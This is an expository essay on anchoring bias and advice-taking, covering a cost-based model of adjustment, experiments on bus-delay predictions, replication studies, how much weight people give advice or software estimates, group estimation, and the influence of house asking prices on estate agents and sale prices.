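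The first step removes 2.6 years of bias for 1 point, so it is well worth taking. The fifth removes 1.06 years and is just worth taking. The sixth would remove only 0.85 years, which is not worth a point, so the person should stop after five steps and answer 1785, with 4.3 years of bias left.

If the person loses 5 points for each year of bias, the sixth step saves more than 4 points, so the person should continue. The twelfth step is the last that saves more points than it uses. After that step, the bias is 0.9 years and the answer is 1788.

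| Steps taken | Bias left (years) | Total cost if a year of bias costs 1 point | Total cost if it costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 65.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 26.3 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 20.1 | 20.7 |

Each step removes only a fraction of the remaining bias, so no number of steps removes all of it. Each further step helps less but takes just as long, so at some point another step is no longer worth taking. If time has any value, the best stopping point therefore leaves some bias towards the starting number.

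We can also write the stopping point as a formula. Let c be the cost of a step, e the cost of a unit of bias, and r the fraction of the bias that survives each step. Treating steps as continuous, the total cost is lowest when the remaining bias equals

c / (e × ln(1/r)).

This gives 4.5 years when an error has minor consequences and 0.9 years when it has serious ones, close to the results of counting whole steps. In simulations of the full procedure, Lieder and colleagues found that the best number of steps was about ten or fewer over a wide range of costs.

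The starting bias doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who started 26 years away would take eight steps rather than five and end up about as close. But in most experiments, more distant anchors leave larger errors. A later version of the model allows for this by assuming that people take the same number of steps for every question, a number that works well on average. Five steps then leave 33% of any initial distance, so the anchoring index is 0.33. After twelve steps, the index is 0.07.

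### Earlier findings and the model

In computer simulations, the later version reproduces ten findings from earlier experiments. People adjust too little from their own starting points and from numbers that experimenters give them. The bias grows as the anchor gets more extreme. It is also larger when people are uncertain, know little about the subject, or have to remember something else at the same time. The other four findings concern payments for accuracy and warnings about anchoring, which seem to help only in some circumstances.

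In the model, uncertainty matters because someone with little idea of the answer finds a wide range of values about equally plausible. They accept nearly every proposed change, up or down, so their guess moves back and forth around the anchor instead of away from it.

It also explains why paying people for accuracy often fails to reduce anchoring. Payment may lead people to take more steps, but extra steps help little if many go the wrong way. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that payment increased adjustment even from numbers supplied by the experimenter, as long as people knew which way to adjust. This counts against Epley and Gilovich's view that people adjust only from numbers they come up with themselves.

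For provided anchors, the model predicts an average anchoring index of 0.53 on Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 questions, close to the measured value, and the predicted and actual indices correlate at 0.62. But the model's success is less impressive because the researchers estimated the size of the steps and the penalty for time separately for most experiments, and the resulting number of steps ranges from 5 to 1,000. In their simulation of one experiment by Simmons and colleagues, payment raised the number of steps from 5 to 1,000 and reduced anchoring by 42%, compared with 8% in the actual experiment. With this much freedom, the model can reproduce the direction of many findings without describing well how people think.

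### Waiting for the bus

A better test is to change the costs and see whether people's answers change as the model predicts. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues did this in two online experiments (*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, 2018). Participants predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, given the timetable and the time he reached the stop. On some days he missed the first bus and took the next. Participants saw ten earlier departure times, made five practice predictions, then made 20 predictions in each of four conditions.

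Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Under a time penalty, people lost 30 points per second, so they had nothing left after just over three seconds. Under an error penalty, they lost 10 points for each unit of error. Everyone made predictions with neither penalty, with each one alone, and with both, in random order. The stakes were small, since 100 points were worth one cent in the first experiment.

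That experiment supplied no anchors, so the researchers inferred the starting point from the answers of 24 participants, after excluding six others who had misunderstood the task. If people start at a and move a share β of the way to the true delay x, their answer is (1−β)a + βx, so a graph of answers against true delays is a straight line with slope β. On average, people seemed to start from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and move 41% of the way to the truth.

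In the second experiment, with 43 participants after exclusions, people first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time. The low anchor was three minutes after the first bus was scheduled to leave, and the high anchor was three minutes after the second bus was scheduled to leave. The table shows the estimated share of the distance that people moved.

| What cost points | Own starting point | Given anchor |
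|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor error | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted furthest when they lost points only for errors and least when they lost points only for taking time, as the model predicts. Both penalties had statistically significant effects in each experiment. Lieder and colleagues point out that because each penalty had only two levels, they cannot tell whether people vary their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of answering.

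The percentages are hard to interpret as adjustment because the true departure time on each trial was partly random. Even the best possible forecaster, who never anchored, would overestimate the shortest delays and underestimate the longest. If the available information explained half of the variation in departure times, a line fitted to that forecaster's predictions against the true times would have a slope of one half. So moving "41% of the way" doesn't mean that people stopped 59% short of where they should have.

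The differences between conditions are more informative, because the buses were about equally unpredictable in all of them. They show that people worked harder when the penalty for errors was high and less hard when the penalty for taking time was high. But people who hurry may simply pay less attention to when the commuter arrived, which would also flatten the line, even if they weren't adjusting from an anchor.

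The results for the given anchors suggest that people were doing something other than stepping. Predictions averaged 12.1 minutes after the high anchor and 10.0 after the low one. In the researchers' example the two buses were 20 minutes apart, which would make the anchoring index about 0.1. If people had started at the given times and moved the experiment's average of 29% of the way to the truth, their predictions would have differed by about 14 minutes rather than 2. Most people must have started somewhere else or not used a starting point at all.

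### Does more time help?

If people stop adjusting because time is short, those in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total. Across the studies combined, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

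Only two of the four are useful tests, because the other two showed no ordinary anchoring that more time could reduce. In one, 290 people marked the distances between cities on a visual scale, and high anchors led to lower estimates than low anchors did. In the other, 60 people had two seconds to look at a grid of letters and then chose between two possible counts of the letter "b". The anchors had no clear effect.

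The two remaining studies used more typical questions and found strong anchoring. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after learning that the true length was above or below a given number. Half had two minutes for 30 rivers, though only the first six counted, and the rest had as long as they liked. On average, the hurried group's estimates were 1,629 kilometres higher for rivers with high anchors than for those with low ones, while the unhurried group's were 1,507 kilometres higher. The difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance.

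In the other, 368 people answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study after seeing an answer that supposedly came from another participant. People without a time limit took 9.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 for people with a seven-second limit, but they were no less anchored.

These results don't refute the cost model outright. Nobody received a reward for accuracy, so people with unlimited time had little reason to use it well. The study also excluded 52 people who ran out of time under the seven-second limit. Those who remained in the hurried group may have known more about the questions, which would hide some of the effect of hurrying. And under the model, extra steps achieve little when people don't know which way to move.

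That last explanation doesn't apply to the river study, because people knew the direction. That makit the hardest study to reconcile with the model, though with 180 people it could have missed a modest effect. Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should give up the idea that people move steadily in one direction away from the anchor, and suggest that they may move back and forth. The Metropolis-Hastings procedure already allows this, but it still implies that the bias shrinks on average as people take more steps.

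### Mental load and warnings

Remembering something while answering should have a similar effect to hurrying, because it makes each step take more effort. In a 2006 experiment by Epley and Gilovich, people who had to keep eight letters in mind moved 72% of the way to the truth, compared with 101% for people who did not. Lieder and colleagues fitted their model to these answers and, as expected, estimated that each step took more effort for people who had to remember the letters.

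Later attempts to repeat such findings have mostly failed. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated three of the original studies with 657 people. They found robust anchoring, but it did not depend on mental load, warnings about anchoring, or how much people enjoy thinking hard. This was true whether people came up with the anchor themselves or the experimenter gave it to them.

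The effect of warnings has the worst replication record. A study of 48 people originally found that warnings increase adjustment from people's own starting numbers. Norris (2019) repeated it three times, with about 200 people each time, and found no consistent effect. FORRT's atlas of replications (attempts to repeat published studies) also lists a 2021 study that failed to find the effect, in its entry for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*. The cost model reproduces the original findings on load and warnings, but that is little evidence for the model if the effects aren't real.

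Cognitive load may still matter, since it strengthened anchoring in the metastudy of 1,968 people. The three replications had a third as many participants in total, so they could easily have missed a small effect. But if people weigh the effort of adjusting further against the consequences of an error, payment for accuracy should matter as much as load, and it made little or no difference in the metastudy. Load could also strengthen anchoring because busy people may recall fewer facts of their own and so rely more on the number in front of them.

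### Whether bias can be optimal, and whether people optimise

A biased answer can be the best one whenever thinking takes time or effort and each further bit of thought helps less than the one before. This is a mathematical result, so no experiment with time limits can refute it, and it holds whether or not people use anything like the Metropolis-Hastings procedure. We can only ask whether the error in a particular case does too little harm to be worth correcting.

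There is little evidence that people actually start at the anchor, adjust in small steps, and stop when another step would take more time and effort than the added accuracy is worth. The bus experiments show that people respond to costs, but not that they do so by adjusting from an anchor. In other studies, giving people more time did not weaken anchoring.

People may also stop early for reasons unrelated to time. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants and suggests that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one study, people first considered whether an outcome would fall within a certain distance of the anchor. They adjusted less when that distance was small, presumably because any given adjustment then seemed larger. This would fit the failure of extra time to help, since someone uncomfortable with a large adjustment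 may still avoid it after ten more seconds of thought. It would also mean that the remaining bias is not a sensible way to save effort.

Even if people choose the best number of steps for their usual starting points, that number can be far too low when someone else picks the start. Suppose someone asks whether Washington was elected before or after 1849. A person who starts there and takes the usual five steps is still about 20 years too late, for a total penalty of 25 points if each year of bias and each step adds 1. Taking twelve steps would reduce the penalty to 16. Ignoring 1849 and starting from 1776 would reduce it to about 9, so replacing a bad starting number helps more than thinking longer about it.

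Using two starting points on opposite sides of the answer is better still. Washington died in 1799, so the election was before that. In the simplified case, five steps up from 1776 lead to 1784.7 and five steps down from 1799 lead to 1792.3. Their average is 1788.5, half a year from the truth. Taking all ten steps from 1776 would leave a bias of 1.4 years. Averaging would also help people who stop at the near edge of a plausible range or who dislike large moves, because their two errors would be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

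## Another person's estimate: how much people use advice and how much they should

A second starting point can also come from somebody else, who will probably make different mistakes. Psychologists study advice with experiments that resemble anchoring experiments, except that people first write down their own estimate. They find that people usually move too little towards another person's estimate, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about anchoring. People tend to underuse good advice in this way, but they still can't completely ignore bad advice.

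### A question about the Suez Canal

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a typical experiment. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own first estimate and an adviser's, and gave a final estimate. They earned a bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. A computer had picked the adviser's estimate at random from 50 given by earlier participants, so the advisers knew about as much as the students.

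The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the adviser's that a person moves. In Yaniv's sample question, the student has said 1905 and the adviser 1830. If the student's final answer is 1885, the weight is

(1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 20/75 ≈ 0.27.

This is the w in the formula for the heir and the dealer. Researchers can calculate it from a single answer, whereas the anchoring index requires two groups.

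### Why averaging works

The canal opened in 1869, so the student's first estimate was 36 years too late and the adviser's was 39 years too early. The average of the two is 1867.5, a year and a half too early. An answer of 1885 is better than either estimate but 16 years too late.

Errors cancel like this when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the adviser had said 1935, both would have been too late. The halfway point, 1920, would then have been 51 years out, exactly the average of the student's error of 36 years and the adviser's of 66. The halfway point's error always equals that average when both estimates are on the same side of the truth, and is always smaller when they are on opposite sides. Over many questions, averaging is therefore at least as accurate as picking one of the two people at random.

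Suppose two people are equally knowledgeable, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on the truth. Their estimates will fall on opposite sides of the truth half the time. The average will be closer to the truth than a given person's estimate on about 65% of questions, and closer than both estimates on about 30%. On any single question, a person may well do better by ignoring the advice. But over many questions, averaging improves accuracy, as it did for the heir and the dealer.

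### How far people move

Yaniv's students moved much less than halfway toward the advice. Their mean weight on it was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had a mean below 0.5. Yet the advisers were slightly more accurate than the students, with a mean error of about 50 years compared with 56. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44.

Average weights on advice of 0.2 to 0.3 are common, according to Himmelstein (2022). Examples include experiments by Harvey and Fischer (1997) in *Taking advice*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, and Soll and Larrick. The average over 129 samples, with 17,296 participants, is somewhat higher at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). This average may be too high, because studies with low weights seem less likely to be published and because researchers usually count a move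 away from the advice as a weight of 0. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Chinese participants took more advice than German ones, mainly because they averaged more often, but still took too little.

People give more weight to advice that they have been led to think is good. The average weight on advice was 0.48 when experimenters suggested that it was good, 0.37 when they gave no indication, and 0.32 when they suggested that it was poor. These averages differ much less than the quality of advice can. Suppose a person's typical error is 20 and an expert's is 10, and their errors are independent. The best weight on the expert's answer is then 0.8, which gives a typical error of about 9. A weight of 0.48 gives a typical error of about 11.5, so this person would do better to adopt the expert's answer, which has a typical error of 10.

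Moving too little toward the advice does less harm when the adviser is only about as accurate as oneself. The mean error of Yaniv's students fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice, which made them more accurate than their advisers too. Yaniv then recalculated the final answers with 0.17, the gap between 0.27 and 0.44, added to every weight on the advice. The students had already achieved about 86% of the improvement that these higher weights would have brought.

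But people often choose between the two numbers instead of averaging them, a more wasteful habit that a low average weight can also conceal. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of the students' answers and 0.7 or more in 22%. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examined more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted it outright.

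This matters because people who give advice the same average weight can gain very different amounts from it. The table shows what happens if the person and the adviser each have a typical error of 20, their errors are independent, and the person can't tell who is right on a particular question.

| How the person reaches an average weight of 0.3 | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Moves 30% of the way every time | 15.2 |
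| Ignores half of the advice and moves 60% of the way to the rest | 17.4 |
| Ignores 70% of the advice and adopts the rest outright | 20.0 |

Someone who always picks one estimate or the other gains nothing from the adviser. Choosing makes sense only for people who can often tell which estimate is better.

### Why people hold back

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. If so, people who know more would move less towards the advice, and they did. The more accurate half of the students gave the advice an average weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. The error formula suggests that the best weights were roughly 0.47 and 0.64, if all the errors were independent and unbiased. By that estimate, the less accurate students were right to move further, but both groups moved only about half as far as they should have.

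This explanation is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Soll and Mannes. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, participants favoured their own estimates just as much when they could no longer see the information behind them. Not knowing how to average can't be the whole explanation either. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants averaged two estimates when both came from other people, but often ignored advice when one estimate was their own, even though they had received the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

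*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions another possibility, that people anchor on their own first estimate. They would then adjust too little towards the adviser's, much as they adjust too little from 1776 in the question about Washington. If so, people who underuse advice are making the same mistake as people who stay too close to an experimenter's number.

There is also a case for being cautious about advice. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that trusting people too much can have very bad results in the rest of their lives. A habit that suits dealings with salespeople may lead to too little trust in an honest stranger. Such caution would also fit Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. This argument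 defends caution as a general policy, but not in an experiment where the adviser has nothing to gain from misleading anyone.

The weight people give advice can also depend on how far it is from their own estimate. If you think a town is 10 miles away and someone tells you 15, you may well revise your estimate a little. If they tell you 80, one of you has probably made a serious mistake. In a second experiment, Yaniv had the computer choose advice that was near to, moderately far from, or very far from each person's first estimate. The better-informed half of the 48 participants gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice a weight of 0.17. The less informed half gave far advice a weight of 0.49, about as much as near advice. Both responses seem sensible, since someone who knows the subject has better grounds for thinking that the other person made the mistake.

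### Advice that deserves no weight

In Yaniv's third experiment, the computer made up the advice by shifting each participant's own estimate up or down by 15 to 75 years. The advice contained the participant's own error plus a random one, so participants would have done best to ignore it, as with a number from a wheel. The 76 participants had no way of knowing this, and gave the advice an average weight of about 0.3.

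The mean error of participants given made-up advice barely changed, falling from 65.6 to 63.4 years. Real advice had reduced errors by about 20% in the first two experiments. This suggests that the earlier improvement came from what the advisers knew, since a second look at the questions did little by itself. Participants gave somewhat more weight to made-up advice that happened to point towards the truth, so they had some ability to tell which advice was better.

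In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told participants that the advice was useless. In four experiments, participants moved their estimates towards it anyway. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice, and it was no weaker when the advice was worse. They conclude that advice works as an anchor, whatever people think of it.

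Harvey and Fischer had found earlier that even experienced people took some advice from novices, and suggested that people are reluctant to reject help completely. They also thought people take advice to share responsibility, because in *Taking advice* experienced participants took about twice as much of it on the most important judgments. Neither motive seems strong when the experimenter has just called the advice useless. But some participants may have wondered, as with the Social Security digits, why an experimenter would show them useless advice.

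People can give useless advice too much weight and still give good advice too little. Perhaps seeing any number shifts their estimate slightly toward it, and when the advice is good, they don't deliberately shift far enough beyond that.

The mistake of giving poor advice some weight is often harmless. If the two people's errors are independent and neither person is biased, someone who moves 32% of the way to a poor adviser's estimate still gains accuracy as long as the adviser's typical error is less than about 2.3 times their own. If the advice contains no information, any movement towards it makes the answer worse on average.

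### When the other estimate comes first

If people discount advice because they have already made their own estimate, they might do better if they didn't make one first. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested this by asking participants how many calories were in foods such as an orange. Participants who could not form their own estimate before seeing other people's were less biased towards their own opinion and gave more accurate answers than those who could.

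This result depends on having several advisers. Suppose five people each have a typical error of 20 and their errors are independent. The average of their estimates has a typical error of about 9. Someone who knows just as much can lower this to about 8 by including their own estimate in the average with equal weight. But Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that people give others' opinions about the same total weight, almost regardless of how many there are. A person who keeps 70% of the weight on their own estimate has a typical error of about 14, so they would be more accurate if they ignored their own estimate and used the advisers' average.

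With a single adviser, however, people do better if they have an estimate of their own. A person without one can only adopt the adviser's, which has a typical error of 20. Someone who moves even 30% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's has a typical error of about 15.

In most anchoring experiments, people see a number before making an estimate but can still use their own knowledge. They seem to move further towards the number than people who have already written down an estimate. The anchoring index averaged 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, compared with an average weight of advice of 0.39, although the questions differed and nobody had presented the anchors as advice. If the number had come from an equally knowledgeable and honest colleague, 0.49 would be almost exactly right. Seeing a good estimate first might therefore do less harm than writing down one's own and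 refusing to change it. But if people later learn that the number was worthless, those who saw it first can't easily undo its influence, whereas those who wrote down their own estimate first can go back to that estimate.

Anchoring also depends on where people think the number came from. Reis, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Anchoring in a Social Context*, showed participants the same anchors either as other participants' answers or with no stated source. In three experiments, anchoring was weaker when the anchors were attributed to other participants. This attribution reduced anchoring more reliably than an explicit warning did, and response times in two of the experiments suggest that people adjusted deliberately.

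Reis and colleagues had expected this because people are more critical of other people's reasoning than of their own. Participants may also take an unexplained number from an experimenter as a hint, but know that another participant's answer is only a guess. Either way, the label made people trust the number less rather than reason better in general. That distrust helps when an experimenter has deliberately chosen numbers far from the truth, but it could have made the answers worse if the numbers had been real estimates by people who knew as much as the participants. The label also doesn't remove anchoring. Röseler and colleagues found a strong effect in their study with a time limit, where the anchors supposedly came from another participant.

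### Groups who see one another's estimates

Yaniv's advisers had answered alone, but in a meeting people usually hear one another's numbers. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people estimate 60, 90, 120 and 170. Their average is 110. If they all see that average and move halfway towards it, their new estimates are 85, 100, 115 and 140. The average individual error falls from 35 to 17.5, but the group's average is still 110 because everyone moved the same share of the way towards it.

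Individual estimates improve in real groups. In one task in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants in groups of six guessed a proportion three times and saw the others' guesses between rounds. The median individual error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third, on a scale from 0 to 100.

However, the members' errors are no longer independent. If four people start with independent errors of 20 and all move halfway to their average, each person's typical error falls to about 13, but the correlation between any two people's errors rises to 0.43. The group's average still has a typical error of 10. The estimates are half as spread out as before, so an outsider who judges the group by how closely its members agree would think it twice as accurate as it is.

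People seem to make this mistake. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argue that people put some trust in agreement even when the opinions are not independent, and that they undervalue independent opinions that conflict. As a result, they can be more confident in their less accurate judgments.

The group's average changes when some people move further than others or when some estimates get more attention. If the person who said 90 refuses to move and the other three move halfway towards the average of 110, the average improves to 107.5. Yaniv's better-informed students gave advice less weight, so discussion may often bring a group closer to its best-informed members. But if everyone sees only the estimate of 170 and moves halfway towards it, the average rises to 140.

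This may be why experiments on groups have disagreed. In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues reported that people who saw others' estimates gave more similar answers, but the group became no more accurate. In 2017, Becker and colleagues found that group averages improved when everyone had equal influence, but that a central person could pull the group towards their own estimate, whether it was good or bad. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as how the group is connected. For example, when a few enormous guesses have pulled the average far above the truth, following one typical member can help.

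If most of a group is wrong in the same direction, seeing one another's estimates can make the members settle on a wrong answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using how far each person moves after seeing the others' estimates to improve the group's estimate. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* reports that selecting the people who resist influence has improved group accuracy. This works only if those people resist because they know more, and some people are just stubborn. A simpler precaution is to collect everyone's estimate before anybody hears another. The group can still discuss the numbers afterwards.

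### Advice from software

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a program's estimate in view. In their new answers, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimates and 0.44 to the program's, and their average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring bias, but 0.44 is a reasonable weight to give an adviser who is about as accurate as oneself. The program looks worse on another measure, whether each answer was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 cases, an expert switched from the correct side to the program's wrong one, and in 29 an expert switched from the wrong side to the program's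 correct one. Nobody repeated the task without the program, so some of these experts might have switched anyway.

Collins defends people who follow a model they have good reason to trust, and argues that the more common mistake is to follow good statistical advice too little. In data from Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants chose to use a statistical model's forecasts and could then change them. The changes made no difference to average accuracy in one group and increased the error in another. Collins also cites a review of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. One would expect this if people move only halfway to the answers of a much better adviser. In that case, warning people against anchoring could make their answers worse. Collins notes that in the experiment on predicting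 students' results, every condition that made people less likely to follow the model's wrong recommendations also made them less likely to follow its correct ones.

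## The asking price of a house: a number that is both evidence and a sales tool

An asking price is the seller's estimate of what a house is worth, but the seller gains if buyers value the house too highly. Still, sellers know their houses well and most want to sell fairly soon, so they rarely ask for wildly unrealistic prices. It therefore makes sense for buyers to give the asking price some weight. In the best-known experiment on this, estate agents gave it a lot of weight but seldom mentioned it.

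### Two houses in Tucson

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale published the experiment in 1987. Plous, in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, says that dozens of estate agents each visited one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. Official appraisals had put one at $74,900 and the other at $135,000. The agents had twenty minutes to look around and a ten-page packet of the information they would normally use to value a house. The packet included asking prices and details of recent sales for other houses in the neighbourhood, but not the appraisal.

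Agents who visited the same house received identical packets except for the asking price, which was 11 to 12 percent below the appraisal, 4 percent below, 4 percent above, or 11 to 12 percent above. The table shows the agents' average answers for the more expensive house, in thousands of dollars. The last row gives the anchoring index, calculated from the lowest and highest asking prices.

| Asking price shown | Appraised value | Suitable asking price | Reasonable price to pay | Lowest offer to accept |
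|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119.9 | 114.2 | 117.7 | 111.5 | 111.1 |
| 129.9 | 126.8 | 127.8 | 123.2 | 122.3 |
| 139.9 | 125.0 | 128.5 | 124.7 | 121.9 |
| 149.9 | 128.8 | 131.0 | 127.3 | 123.8 |
| Index | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The cheaper house produced similar results. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) reports that students who toured a house also gave higher valuations when the asking price was higher. In *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment with agents and students, the agents' anchoring index was 0.67.

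When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for their three main considerations, only one in ten mentioned the asking price. Plous suggests that some agents were reluctant to admit relying on someone else's figure, but that many were unaware of its influence. An agent could also have honestly left out the asking price because it ranked fourth, after size, condition and nearby sales, although an index of almost 0.5 is high for a fourth consideration.

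Most of the effect came from the lowest price. Agents who saw $129,900 appraised the house at about $12,600 more than those who saw $119,900, while another $20,000 on the asking price raised appraisals by only about $2,000. Each average comes from a small number of agents, so this pattern may be due to chance. Agents could also reasonably trust a low asking price more than a high one, because a seller who asks too little usually loses money.

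The agents who saw the most inflated price also came closest to the official appraisal. Their estimates averaged about $6,000 below it, compared with about $21,000 below for those who saw the lowest price. This was partly luck, since agents tended to value this house at less than the appraiser had.

### Why asking prices follow value

A seller can list a house at any price, but one who asks too much will probably wait longer for a buyer, or not find one, while still paying the mortgage and taxes. Economists call a number like this a costly signal, meaning that people lose something by falsifying it.

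Suppose every extra $1,000 a seller asks adds $100 to the final price, and the cost of waiting rises with the square of the excess, from $250 when the seller asks $5,000 too much to $1,000 when the seller asks $10,000 too much. The seller then does best by asking $5,000 too much, which adds $500 to the price at a cost of $250. At $10,000 the seller only breaks even, and at $15,000, roughly the largest exaggeration in the Tucson experiment, the seller loses $750.

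If all sellers face the same costs, they all add $5,000. Buyers who know this can subtract it, like the heir who knows the dealer's markup, and learn what the seller thinks the house is worth. The markup then deceives nobody, but no seller can safely leave it out, because buyers would subtract $5,000 anyway.

In practice, waiting costs some sellers more than others. If it costs a patient seller half as much, that seller's best markup is $10,000, and a buyer who can't tell the two sellers apart doesn't know how much to subtract. When Boston prices fell after a boom, owners who stood to sell at a loss asked for more than other owners, by 25 to 35 percent of the prospective loss. Sellers also do not fully know the current demand for their homes, as Anenberg (2016) found from listings and sales in *Information Frictions and Housing Market Dynamics*.

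The asking price can also be biased downward, because some sellers ask for less than they expect to get to attract competing bidders. *Precision in a Seller's Market* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) reports that 70% of the properties sold in Amsterdam in 2017 went for more than the asking price. A buyer there who routinely subtracted a markup would have been correcting in the wrong direction.

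### How much weight the agents should have given it

The Tucson agents had already seen the house and the nearby sales, so the asking price could help them only if the seller knew something they didn't, such as how often the basement floods. The seller had probably looked at the same nearby sales. If so, the agents' and the seller's estimates would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose an agent's own valuation of the $135,000 house has a typical error of $8,000, or about 6%. The table uses the earlier formula to show how far the agent should move that valuation towards the asking price, corrected for the usual markup.

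| Typical error of the corrected asking price | Best share if errors are independent | Best share if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $12,000 | 31% | 14% |
| $16,000 | 20% | 0% |

An index of 0.49 is therefore about right if the asking price is as accurate as the agent's own estimate, and too high if it is less accurate. It was probably less accurate, since the agents priced houses for a living and sellers differ so much in patience and knowledge. But the mistake would have been small. If the typical error was $8,000 in an agent's own estimate and $12,000 in the asking price, an agent who moved 49% of the way to the asking price would have a typical error of about $7,200 if the two errors were independent and $8,700 if they correlated at 0.5. Students' own estimates would have had much larger errors, so they had good reason to move further toward the asking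 price than the agents did.

Some evidence suggests that professionals use asking prices because they are easy to use. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that negotiators who knew the property market often gave too little weight to price information that was hard to process, and based their expectations on the asking price instead. If the Tucson agents did the same, their mistake was to give too little weight to the nearby sales.

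Chapman and Johnson say that the asking price "should be irrelevant to the appraised value". This is a reasonable rule for an appraiser working for a bank, which already knows the price and wants an independent check on it. If the appraiser has quietly moved towards that price, the bank will count it twice. But it is a poor rule for somebody deciding what to pay. Northcraft and Neale never told their agents that the asking price was uninformative, unlike experimenters who use openly random numbers.

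The asking price was uninformative because the experimenters had assigned it at random. An agent who knew this should have ignored it, but these agents had learned about asking prices from real sellers and had no reason to think this one was different. They were in the same position as the participants Collins defended, who followed a computer model after the experimenters had overstated its accuracy. Random assignment shows that the asking price caused the difference in valuations, and that a good packet and years of experience did not prevent it. To find out whether agents rely on asking prices too much, researchers would have to give them real ones and compare their valuations with what the houses later sold for.

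### Do higher asking prices raise sale prices?

Sales records contain real asking prices, but they may omit things that buyers can see, such as a new kitchen. The kitchen raises both the asking price and the sale price, so the two would move together even if no buyer anchored.

Suppose we compare houses of the same size, age and location. Their asking prices differ because of unseen quality, which buyers pay for in full, and because of markups, of which buyers pay a share β. If quality and markups are unrelated, each extra dollar of asking price goes with an extra

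(Q + βM) / (Q + M)

dollars of sale price, where Q is the variance of unseen quality and M the variance of markups. If the two variances are equal and β is zero, this comes to 50 cents. A careless researcher would then find about the same index as in Tucson without any anchoring at all.

Researchers have several ways to account for qualities of a house that their data don't record. If the house has sold before, they can check whether it went for more than its recorded features would predict. A higher price suggests unrecorded quality, though the earlier buyer may just have overpaid. Genesove and Mayer (2001) used earlier sales this way to study sellers facing a loss. Zhou, Clapp and Lu-Andrews (2020) instead used officially assessed values, which are available for houses that have not sold before, and got similar results. In Norway, an independent appraiser inspects the home and writes a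 valuation, which researchers can compare with the asking price.

Bucchianeri and Minson (2013), in *A Homeowner's Dilemma*, analysed more than 14,000 sales, accounting for each house's recorded features, location and time of sale. Higher asking prices went with higher sale prices, and further analyses suggested that neither unrecorded differences in quality nor the sellers' motives were likely to explain this. But the effect was tiny, as asking 10 to 20 percent too much raised the sale price of an average home by only $117 to $163.

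On a $135,000 house, overpricing by 10 percent adds $13,500 to the asking price, and the seller gets back about one cent for each extra dollar. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting one more week for the money would cost about $130, which would cancel most or all of the gain. If this estimate is right, overpricing is hardly worth the trouble.

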